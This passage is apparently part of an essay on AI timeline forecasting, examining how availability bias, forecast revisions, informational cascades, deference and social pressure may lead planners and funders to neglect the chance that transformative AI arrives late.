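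Shortage of time has a similar effect. Johnson noted in 1974 that army intelligence analysts often threw out doubtful reports because they were too busy to deal with them, although the reports could have been valuable with better methods for using them. A planning team with a week to write a strategy may drop the less likely scenarios for the same reason. More forecasting won't necessarily help. Murphy and colleagues cite research suggesting that people will pay to reduce uncertainty even when it doesn't change their decisions.

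Few organisations publish their reasoning, so it is unclear how much this contributes to the neglect of late arrival. Coefficient Giving's policy of hedging across timelines shows that even a large funder can avoid adopting a single date, at least on paper.

An organisation can also use a different date for each decision. On Kokotajlo's March curve, an emergency plan should be ready by 2027, the 10th percentile, because being late could be disastrous. Project B's team should check the 90th percentile. This gives both teams a firm date other than the median.

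Annual budgets make long projects less risky than they look. Suppose B costs $1 million a year for the 11 years from January 2026 to January 2037, and the funder stops paying if AI arrives. On the March probabilities, the funder would expect to spend at most about $7.4 million. Counting the full $11 million as B's cost therefore overstates the likely spending, and assuming that B will fail in 2030 leaves out its possible benefits.

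### How to test this with AI forecasts

Most of the evidence above comes from drawings, stories and factual questions, so it shows that these habits exist but not that they explain anyone's AI plans. Researchers could test best-guess reasoning directly by asking grantmakers, career advisers and students to choose between Projects A and B under two forecasts. Both forecasts would have a median of 2030, but one would give a 24% chance of arrival after January 2037 and the other 4%.

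B is worth 24 under the first forecast and 4 under the second, while A is worth 10 under both. People who use the whole distribution should choose B under the first forecast and A under the second. Those who reason from 2030 will choose A both times, and those who always favour a project that might pay off late will choose B both times. The second forecast is needed because people sometimes consider several cases when they shouldn't, as they did in the experiment with the professor's books.

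The researchers could then vary what participants do before choosing. Some would see only the median, some would see a table of probabilities, and some would write down their own probability for each period. If AI forecasts work like the children's drawings, writing the probabilities down will help much more than reading them. Another group could first commit to a single planning year, to imitate an organisation's budget. The researchers could tell a further group that they will later find out what the rejected project would have achieved. If this makes people more willing to choose B, one-sided regret is probably part of the explanation.

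The researchers should give another group the same numbers, but about a volcano instead of AI. If grantmakers choose well for the volcano and badly for AI, the problem is their beliefs about AI rather than how they handle probabilities. The researchers could also measure overprecision by asking everyone for 80% intervals on several dozen AI questions that will resolve within a year, then counting how many of the correct answers fall inside those intervals.

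Hypothetical choices can't fully reproduce the pressures of awarding real money. But if experienced grantmakers switched from B to A when the probability of late arrival fell, best-guess reasoning would be unlikely to explain any neglect of late arrival in their real grants.

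## Does recent AI progress hide the late years or rightly make them less likely?

People who follow AI closely have seen rapid progress, and many of them now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to. They may be learning from the evidence. But they may also be judging the future by what comes to mind most easily, and breakthroughs come to mind more easily than abilities that AI still lacks.

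### Why a stall is hard to picture

Psychologists call this habit the availability heuristic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named it in 1973, played people recordings of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down all the names they could recall, which included about 12 of the famous ones and 8 of the rest.

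The heuristic also affects judgements about things people have to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman asked how many different committees a group of ten people could form. The median guess was 70 for committees of two, which are easier to picture, and 20 for committees of eight. The right answer is 45 for both, since every committee of two leaves out a different group of eight.

AI breakthroughs are like the famous names. A solved mathematical problem has a date and a headline, but when AI fails to gain an ability, there is no event to report. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor; only the solved problem made the news.

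Late arrival is also hard to imagine. A story in which transformative AI arrives in 2050 usually needs an obstacle that nobody has identified yet, followed by years of failed attempts to get past it, while arrival in 2028 only requires more of what is happening now.

One survey result fits this account. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts from 421 people, most of whom found the survey through an AI newsletter and its posts on X. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name technology as their country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. People who read about AI every day may have overestimated how much everyone else thinks about it. But the same forecasters expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. So if vivid news distorted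 their view of AI's commercial prospects, it didn't make them too optimistic.

Availability can also favour late dates, because a disappointing year can make a stall easy to picture. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, he wrote that events such as an apparent slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had probably shaped his intuitions. If availability drives forecasts, they should move earlier after news of progress and later after news of setbacks.

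### How far have forecasts moved?

Within five years, the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5, according to an 80,000 Hours graph that Ord reproduced for Forethought. Five years of that 45-year drop came from the passage of time, so the expected date moved about 40 years earlier.

The meanings of "short" and "long" AI timelines have changed too. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, described the shift in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025). She recalled an 8,500-word post from 2016 by Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, justifying a chance of more than 10% that advanced AI would exist by 2036. As Ord summarises her essay, "short" timelines used to mean 10 to 20 years, while people with "long" timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next 30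 years, or perhaps even this century. Now many people with "long" timelines expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years.

This change can lead a planner to overlook the late years. A foundation that says it has prepared for long timelines may have prepared only for transformative AI arriving by 2036, which its staff would have called a short timeline in 2016. Someone considering a project whose benefits would come in 2060 should therefore ask which years the foundation means by "long".

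### Who expected too little progress?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that forecasters had generally expected too little progress. This is evidence against the idea that forecasts have become earlier because people overreact to exciting news, since overreaction should have led them to expect too much. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

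| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

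Todd included his own errors. He had given only a 7% chance of the mathematical result by December 2027, although he was more optimistic than most forecasters on both tests. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but progress stayed on the fast trend. He may have been too optimistic about revenue, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

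Scoring forecasts before they are due makes it easier to find that they were too slow than that they were too fast. If AI reaches a level in 2026 that was forecast for 2030, the forecast was clearly too slow, but nobody can show that a 2030 forecast was too fast until 2030. Some of Todd's most striking cases, including the 2054 median, were scored before they were due. This doesn't make the errors any smaller, but a tally in 2031 could include more forecasts that were too fast.

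The forecasts that Epoch AI analysed avoid this problem, because they all concerned the end of 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five AI tests, including FrontierMath, where it was 40% and the result was 40.7%. It was 12 to 20 percentage points too low on two others and seven points too high on the fifth. These forecasters were unusually bullish, since half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. So people often underestimated AI, but some had the pace about right a year ahead.

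Epoch AI also compared forecasters who expected such machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The later group predicted the 2025 results slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Someone can expect AGI to arrive late because they think AI will improve slowly or because they think test scores are a poor guide to how far away AGI is. Fast progress is strong evidence against the first view but much weaker evidence against the second.

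### Patel's change of mind

Patel (2026) now expects superintelligence sooner because of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote on 13 November that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

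He was reacting to memorable events. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 an AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. But he also explained why progress in mathematics should predict progress in AI research. AI is best at well-defined problems whose answers it can check, and Patel thinks such problems make up more of AI research than of mathematics. He also cited less dramatic evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February.

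A vivid event can also be strong evidence, so Patel's being impressed doesn't show that he overreacted. To find out, we would need to know how much the same facts in a dry table would have changed his view.

### A test for forecast revisions

A forecaster's own revisions can help to separate learning from overreaction. Let pₜ be the probability that a forecaster gives at time t to AI arriving by some fixed date, such as January 2037. If the forecaster uses all the available information well, then

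E[pₜ₊₁ | everything known at t] = pₜ.

A forecaster's best guess of next year's probability should be this year's probability. Someone who puts the probability at 50% but expects to put it at 60% next year already has a reason to put it at 60% now. Revisions should therefore average out to zero, and one revision should not help anyone predict the next.

Suppose a piece of news justifies raising a forecast from 40% to 60%. A forecaster who underreacts might go to 50% and reach 60% only later, while one who overreacts might jump to 75% and then come back down. Repeated revisions in one direction therefore suggest underreaction, and repeated reversals suggest overreaction.

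The rule applies to probabilities, but most published revisions are to medians, which can move a lot when the probabilities change only a little. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%. The AI Futures Project estimates that his median moved from about 2070 to about 2050 over the same period.

We also see forecasters revise their dates only while transformative AI has not arrived. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of arrival in the coming year and 50% by 2030, and the year passes with no arrival and no other news, the chance of arrival by 2030 falls to 30/80, or 37.5%, because the first 20% has been ruled out. Even a perfect forecaster's dates will drift later while nothing arrives. This hardly matters for someone who thinks arrival is decades away, but it matters for someone whose median is two years away.

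### What the published revisions show

Kokotajlo has an unusually long public record of median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project's history of these forecasts covers 2018 to January 2026, and the group's later updates extend it.

| Period | Median at the start and end | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to December 2022 | About 2070 to 2027 | Four, all earlier |
| February 2025 to January 2026 | 2027 to December 2030 | Four, all later |
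| April to November 2026 | December 2030 to before November 2028 | Three, all earlier |

Between these periods his median stayed at 2027 for two years. Over the whole record it moved 11 times and changed direction only twice. If each move were equally likely to go either way, regardless of the previous one, two or fewer changes of direction would occur only about 5% of the time. This looks like underreaction, as if Kokotajlo repeatedly revised his forecast too little and then had to revise it again.

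The same record can look like overreaction. If each period counts as one change of mind, he moved earlier, then later, then earlier again, reversing direction each time. That pattern would appear by chance one time in four. The result depends on whether three announcements in a year count as three revisions or one, and the record doesn't settle that. One of the shifts to a later date exists only because the AI Futures Project read "around 2030" as mid-2030. Without that shift, the 5% becomes 9%.

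The reversals may have been justified, because the evidence also changed direction. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, partly because AI's capacity for long coding tasks was doubling about every four months rather than the five and a half the forecasters had assumed. In 2025, some of the shifts to later dates were also to be expected from a forecaster with a median of 2027 who saw the months pass without AGI. The August 2026 figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so part of that move may reflect a more clearly stated question.

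Eli Lifland's record gives somewhat better support for underreaction. His median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Five moves would all go the same way by chance one time in 16. After April 2025 he moved later, then earlier again. He has also explained why he might have been slow. In 2021 he was discounting early forecasts because he thought people who worked on AI and AI safety leaned towards them. A year later he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two AI tests. Lifland and Kokotajlo work together and see the same evidence, so their records are not independent.

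The latest revision was the most abrupt. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of that much speed-up by November. A surprise of this size suggests that the model underestimated how quickly AI would speed up progress. But METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up at Anthropic of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the truth is near the bottom of that range, the forecasters may have revised their forecasts too far. However, they also checked several other trends, most of which pointed to a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

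These records can't show much more, because the rule describes an average over many possible histories and there is only one history of AI. If AI is developing unusually fast, even a perfect forecaster will be surprised in the same direction several times. Dozens of short-term questions make a better test than one person's median, even though they are not fully independent. On that evidence, forecasters in general have underreacted to AI progress over the past two years. If they are still underreacting, and the abilities they underestimated are the ones that determine when transformative AI arrives, then late arrival is less likely than their current forecasts imply.

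### How a median can fall while the tail stays put

Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster gives a 30% chance that current methods will run into a serious obstacle, delaying transformative AI until after January 2037. The forecaster spreads the other 70% evenly over the next ten years, so each year gets 7% and the median arrival date is in early 2034.

Now suppose progress speeds up, and the forecaster decides that transformative AI will arrive within five years unless there is an obstacle. Each of those years gets a 14% chance, and the median moves to mid-2030, more than three years earlier than before. The chance of arrival after January 2037 is still 30%, so the slow Project B is still worth 30 units.

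Some forecasters expect rapid progress in the near term even though they think transformative AI will arrive late. Patel reports that Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but that he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year.

The forecaster should also ask whether the fast progress makes an obstacle less likely. That depends on how likely such progress was with an obstacle and without one. If AI would have solved the same mathematical problems either way, because the obstacle lies elsewhere, the 30% should not change. If the progress was twice as likely without an obstacle, the 30% falls to about 18%, and if it was four times as likely, to just under 10%. Project B beats Project A when the chance of late arrival is above 10%, so the funder should keep choosing B unless the progress was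 at least 3.9 times as likely without an obstacle.

### How many benchmarks remain?

Ord thinks an obstacle could easily remain despite the recent progress. AI systems keep going from poor to nearly perfect scores on standard tests of ability, called benchmarks. Each time, people tend to assume the current benchmark is the last important one. But nobody knows how many are left, and there could be one more layer of ability to master, or ten. Even if the length of coding task that AI can complete keeps growing exactly on trend, nobody knows what length corresponds to AGI.

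Forecasters who expect early arrival accept part of this. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what task length would correspond to their Automated Coder milestone, or even whether any finite length would. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required length from three years of human work to one, citing how impressive a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was. An impressive model is good evidence of how fast AI is improving but weaker evidence of how good it has to be, so the availability heuristic may have had some influence on that change.

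The group now gives most weight to a measure with a clearer end point, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo thinks the speed-up must rise from twofold to about twentyfold before AI can replace them. This helps forecast when AI will automate coding, but it doesn't identify the last ability needed for transformative AI.

The same limit applies to scoring a scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's final surge from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This projection holds only if the scenario includes every slow step.

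Ord also points out that AI has recently improved most at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably. In mathematics and coding, a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Learning to run a profitable café this way might require running 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Even within mathematics, Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions or invent new fields, rather than prove what someone else has stated. When calculators automated a large part of mathematicians' work, other parts turned out to matter more.

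For these reasons, another solved conjecture is weak evidence about the obstacle. A model that ran a real business well for a year would be much stronger evidence, because people cannot easily turn that job into thousands of quick attempts with a clear score.

### Could automated research clear the obstacle?

Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or invent new fields. Mathematicians value new concepts for their own sake, but AI companies mainly want methods that work. Trying huge numbers of small ideas and combining results from neighbouring fields would therefore achieve more in AI research than in mathematics. If AI can do this, it only has to get good at AI research, and the systems it helps to build can learn the other abilities. Patel expects such research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3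 and GPT-6.

One critic objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work. Researchers have to turn a vague goal into a score that a model can't cheat, and AI may not be able to do that for them. Patel answered that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. He added that improvements found on narrow tasks often help with other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also works for images.

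His reply is strongest for obstacles that show up in such measures. An AI researcher could make steady progress on every measure and still lack an ability that nobody has thought to measure, or one that takes years of real experience to test. Automation may not remove every delay either. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report on research that cannot all happen at once, a constraint that could delay runaway progress even after AI has automated AI research. If one experiment depends on the result of another, adding researchers doesn't let both run at the same time.

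Suppose again that the chance of a serious obstacle is 30%, but that automated research might clear it before January 2037. Project B is still the better choice if the chance of clearing it is below two thirds. The funder could also partly accept both arguments against late arrival. If recent progress was twice as likely without an obstacle as with one, and automated research has an even chance of clearing an obstacle in time, the chance of late arrival falls to about 9%, and Project A becomes slightly better.

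That 9% leaves out deliberate delay, which fast progress could make more likely. In November, when Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier, they also called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments respond to the same breakthroughs that shorten forecasts by imposing a long pause, transformative AI could arrive late even without a technical obstacle.

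## How do communities come to share one expected date?

Groups that follow much the same news of AI progress settle on different dates. In February 2026, leaders who answered the survey for the Summit on Existential Security gave a median date of 2033 for AGI. That spring, a broader panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050. Wording probably doesn't explain most of this 17-year gap, because the Summit's definition, which included manual work, was in most respects harder to meet. The panel predicted when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI arrives, but probably not 17 years.

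Part of the gap must come from the groups themselves. It could depend on who joins, whom members trust, which side they take and which opinions help their careers. Any of these could give a group a shared median date, but sharing a median doesn't mean neglecting late arrival. A group that agrees on 2033 can still fund projects that finish in 2050.

### Who joins, and who gets invited

Most people in a field can come to expect the same date without anyone changing their mind, if people who expect that date are more likely to join. Suppose 1,000 people know enough about AI to work on its risks, and half expect transformative AI in 2035 and half in 2060. If 10% of the first half and 2% of the second choose this work, the field will have 50 people who expect 2035 and 10 who expect 2060, so its median will be 2035.

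A comment under *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* describes this kind of sorting in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Someone who thinks talk of AI catastrophe is bad science fiction will either stay out of the movement or work on another of its causes, and so is unlikely to spend time arguing about AI. The comment is about doubting the danger, not the date, but expecting AI to come late is one reason to think the danger isn't urgent.

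When the Summit's organisers published their results, a critic objected that they had invited people partly because those people agreed with one set of ideas. According to the critic, the organisers then gave the guests memos by the people most central to those ideas, polled the guests, and presented the results as what leaders in the field believe. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and threats to humanity's survival.

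An organiser agreed that the event selected for such beliefs, as a meeting about these threats would, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied, because attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another critic listed five schools of thought that the guest list might have missed, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

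Most of this argument was about priorities, especially whether the memos had made attendees worry more about people using AI to seize power. The critics did not show that the organisers had turned anyone away for expecting AI late, and it is not clear that inviting more campaigners for a pause would have moved the median date later. But another commenter did connect selection to dates, arguing that people who think AGI is very far off have less reason to worry about AI safety, and so less reason to become leaders in it. This selection happens years before organisers decide whom to invite.

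The leaders' medians are also close together, with the middle half spanning only five years. One reader estimated from a published graph that the middle half of medians for AI researchers surveyed in 2023 run from about 2045 to after 2120, a range at least 15 times as wide. The researchers answered more than two years earlier, before much of the recent progress. They were also asked about automating every task or occupation, while the leaders were asked about more than 90% of roles. One commenter thought the change from "all" to "90%" explained most of the difference, but the reader who made the comparison thought the main reason was that the surveys covered different people. Nobody has asked both groups the same question in the same month, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from surveying different people.

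People who joined the field because they expected fast progress are a selected group, but they may have understood something others missed. By Todd's count, most forecasters have underestimated AI over the past two years.

Selection can explain an early shared median, but not why people would ignore late arrival dates they consider possible. A person only needs to take early arrival seriously to join the field. Someone with Ord's forecast, on which late arrival is slightly more likely than not, still has plenty of reason to work on AI safety now. But the field loses people who could explain in detail how progress might stall, which makes late arrival harder for everyone else to picture.

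### How sensible people end up copying

Deference, or adopting a view because others hold it, can spread a few people's opinion through a whole community even if everyone reasons well. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how this happens in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an informational cascade, each newcomer's best choice is to follow the people who went before, whatever the newcomer's own information suggests. In one of their examples, a journal referee who learns that two other journals have rejected a paper has reason to lean towards rejecting it too. A third funder could likewise lean towards rejecting a slow project that two others have turned down.

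Suppose AI will arrive either "soon", before January 2037, or "late", and both are equally likely at first. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer two times in three and so doubles the odds of the answer it supports. They speak in turn, hearing the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them, and each gives the answer that seems more likely. If the two are tied, they follow their own evidence.

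| Speaker | Private evidence | Odds for "soon" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Soon | 2 to 1 | Soon |
| Bob | Soon | 4 to 1 | Soon |
| Carol | Late | 2 to 1 | Soon |
| Dan | Late | 2 to 1 | Soon |

After Ann and Bob have spoken, the odds are 4 to 1 for "soon". Carol's evidence halves them to 2 to 1, so she still answers "soon". She would have given that answer whatever her evidence, so Dan learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position she was. Everyone after him is too, so a thousand people could agree on the strength of two pieces of evidence.

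If Ann and Bob disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next two people start afresh, so a cascade begins with the first pair who agree. If each person is right with probability 2/3, both members of a pair are right with probability 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/9. One cascade in five is therefore wrong. In the 1992 model, people toss a coin when the evidence is tied, so Bob sometimes repeats Ann's answer against his own evidence. With the same accuracy, this raises the share of wrong cascades to two in seven.

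Copying still helps each person, since someone who relied only on their own evidence would be wrong one time in three. But the group leaves most of its evidence unused. If 101 people shared what they had, most of the evidence would point the wrong way less than one time in a thousand.

Cascades also occur outside the model. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, cite research on transplant patients who refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them. In field experiments at the Chicago Board of Trade, finance professionals followed other people's wrong choices even when their own information favored a different choice.

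### Whom do people defer to about AI?

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were treating each other's forecasts as independent when everything the community knew came from perhaps ten people. Clarke and a colleague then asked forum users whose views on timelines they relied on most. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports the 91 replies. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecasting report at Open Philanthropy, and each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo and three other well-known figures came next, two of whom the organisers grouped with Cotra because their views rested on similar assumptions.

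Anyone could answer the survey, so its 91 respondents may not be typical. Some may also have claimed an independent view because people admire having one. A commenter on the results admitted that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had "trickled down" into what felt like a personal opinion.

Another commenter, under Clarke's post, had tried to trace one of these opinions to its source. In 2018, more than a dozen people said that AI was about to reach a certain level of ability, and their reason was that smart people they trusted believed it. Those the commenter questioned further had heard it from other smart people, and the commenter traced it back to Demis Hassabis. The prediction came true about a year later, but almost nobody in the chain could explain the reasoning behind it.

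Deference makes people's medians similar, but not necessarily early. People who deferred to Cotra in 2022 would have moved towards about 2040. In a forum exchange from the early 2020s, a forecaster who expected AI soon argued that cascades were making timelines too long. The forecaster had polled readers, and their independent estimates were earlier than the ones they gave after allowing for other people's views.

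The order in which people speak also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first speaker is known to be even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone else will follow at once, so the group will rely on a single piece of evidence. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduced this problem. A foundation could do the same by asking its newest staff for their forecasts before the director gives one.

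### Why reasons and probabilities help

Dan learned nothing from Carol's answer because she could only say "soon" or "late". If everyone gave a probability instead, Ann would put the chance of "soon" at 67% and Bob would put it at 80%. Carol, whose evidence pointed to "late", would then say 67%, but she would have said 89% if it had pointed to "soon". Dan could work out from her number what she had seen, and the group would keep learning.

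Carol's exact median year would also reveal something about her evidence, since that evidence would make her median later. But people often learn from each other's decisions, which are usually yes or no. A student who sees three friends give up their doctorates can't tell whether each friend gave late arrival a 5% or a 45% chance.

Giving reasons helps more, because listeners can then judge the evidence for themselves. But as a reader of Clarke's post noted, someone who hears technical reasons for expecting AI in a certain number of years may think they are weighing those reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. Listeners may also miss the best counterarguments, because a speaker who expects AI soon may not know or mention them.

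One forecaster tries to prevent cascades by publishing probabilities close to those they would give without deferring to anyone. In response to Ord's essay, they gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. After they allowed for other experts' views, their distribution was a little wider and its median later. Publishing the less deferential forecast gives other forecasters better evidence, but a planner who copies it will get a forecast slightly narrower and earlier than the forecaster's final view. Publishing both would preserve that evidence and let planners use the final view.

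A cascade alone doesn't make anyone neglect late arrival. Carol answers "soon" but still sees a one-in-three chance of "late". For her, the slow Project B is worth 33 units and the safe Project A is worth 10, so she should support B.

The danger is double counting, which worried Clarke. Suppose five people have said "soon" before Carol speaks, and she treats their answers as independent. She will put the odds of "soon" at 32 to 1, or 16 to 1 after counting her own evidence for "late". That leaves a 6% chance of "late", so she will reject B. But only the first two answers carried any information, so the chance of "late" should still have been 33%. The double counting would have removed most of the late years from her forecast, so she would not be ignoring years that she believed in.

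Choosing one expert to trust can also remove late dates from a plan. Someone unsure whom to believe half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result. This is worse for one person than averaging the six forecasts, but it has an advantage for a community. If a hundred people each rolled a die, they would spread their plans across the six forecasts, whereas if they all trusted the same forecaster's median, they would all plan for the same year.

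### Taking sides

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord complains that people side with either short or long AI timelines and "rub it in" when new evidence favours their side. He thinks the two sides often describe different parts of the same forecast. One says that AI could transform the world within a few years, and the other says that it is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than just a few. Ord believes both claims, so neither label fits him.

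The labels also exaggerate disagreements. Patel expected a debate when he brought Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil together in November 2026, but they agreed on much more than he had anticipated. They disagreed mainly about the chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, but both thought their probabilities were not hugely different and that either was high enough to require a serious plan.

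Loyalty to a side can distort how people treat evidence. A comment under Clarke's post calls one version of this "anti-deference". When the sceptic Gary Marcus argues that today's systems can't lead to AGI, people in AI safety may react by expecting AGI even sooner. His argument should move their forecasts later if it has some merit, and otherwise leave them roughly unchanged.

Of the social forces considered so far, taking sides is the most likely to make people neglect late arrival even when they think it is possible. Someone known for short timelines who mentions a 24% chance of arrival after 2037 may seem to be conceding the argument. It is easier to say "short", and colleagues who hear only that word will plan for early arrival. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described a related process, the availability cascade, in which a simple idea spreads partly because people want to seem up to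 date, whether or not they fully believe it.

The evidence for this in AI is thin. In one forum discussion, a commenter described timelines as a dividing line between close-knit groups and compared the arguments to politics. The commenter also found it hard to discuss timelines with people who think AI may kill them within two years, because their fear is understandable and spreads easily. Nobody has compared the probability of late arrival that people give in private with what they tell their own side. In the early-2020s exchange, participants argued about whether 20 years counted as "long", then agreed to give numbers instead of using "long" or "short".

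### What does it cost to name a date?

People may also lean towards arrival dates that help their careers. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, describes conditions in which this could happen. Transformer is a news site whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of the organisations the article covers. Donors with ties to effective altruism provide much of the money for AI safety, and many researchers work, live and socialise with people from the organisations that fund or might hire them. One researcher building a new team found it much easier to take on someone he knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. Strangers are probably also more likely to hold unusual views about when transformative AI will arrive.

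At AI companies the pressure may be more direct. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would become than for claims about its downsides. That would make optimistic forecasts of AI's abilities easier to publish than warnings.

These accounts show how pressure towards early dates could arise, but Transformer reports no case of anyone losing a job or a grant for expecting transformative AI to arrive late. Coefficient Giving says it hedges across timelines, which gives it a reason to want some grantees who plan for late arrival. Colleagues may also share an expected date partly because people choose workplaces that suit the date they already expect. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect AGI to take off within two years may feel they can't stand around writing papers. Such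 people would tend to leave universities for companies and nonprofits, so expectations would come to differ between workplaces even if nobody enforced a date.

For a long time, academics had more to lose from naming an early date. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most of them regarded research on existential risks from AI as "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that even experts are still often sceptical of research on catastrophic risks.

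Such attitudes probably hid some early forecasts. In the early-2020s exchange, the forecaster reported that people with timelines under 15 years often kept quiet about them or were vague about their reasons. Some feared spreading dangerous information, and the public tended to think early dates were crazy. If this was common, published forecasts were later than private ones, and some of the shift towards early dates since then may have been people admitting what they already thought.

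The stigma has weakened. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Early dates also don't seem to be fringe in government circles. In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reported that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. People who answer a survey about AI may be unusually interested in it, but early dates have clearly spread beyond the AI safety community, so selection into that community can't fully explain them.

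Betting could reward accuracy instead of popularity, but it works badly for AI timelines. One sceptic of short timelines offered to bet $10,000 that superintelligence would not arrive by the end of 2028. Several prominent people who worried about AI turned the bet down, and the sceptic suspected that they didn't really believe in short timelines. A commenter pointed out that someone who expects superintelligence to be a disaster could win the bet and never enjoy the money. The sceptic would have to pay such a person up front, and they would repay the money with a penalty if superintelligence hadn't arrived by January 2029. The sceptic had made a bet like this with someone else. But a bet on one date shows only which side of that date a person favours, and it gives them no reason to think about later dates such as 2045.

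### How a vote can lose the late years

A group can neglect late arrival by agreeing on a date before it chooses a project, even without deference, loyalty or career pressure. Five grantmakers who all accept Kokotajlo's March 2026 probabilities would each choose B if asked which project to fund.

Now suppose the chair first asks whether transformative AI will arrive before January 2037, so that the panel can agree on an assumption. Each member thinks this is 76% likely, so all five say yes. B is worth nothing under that assumption, so they fund A. Their unanimous vote makes the date look settled, although each member thought there was a 24% chance it was wrong.

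The chair could avoid this by asking each member for the chance that transformative AI arrives after January 2037, instead of a yes or no, and averaging the answers.

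## Does it matter if AI will solve other problems anyway?

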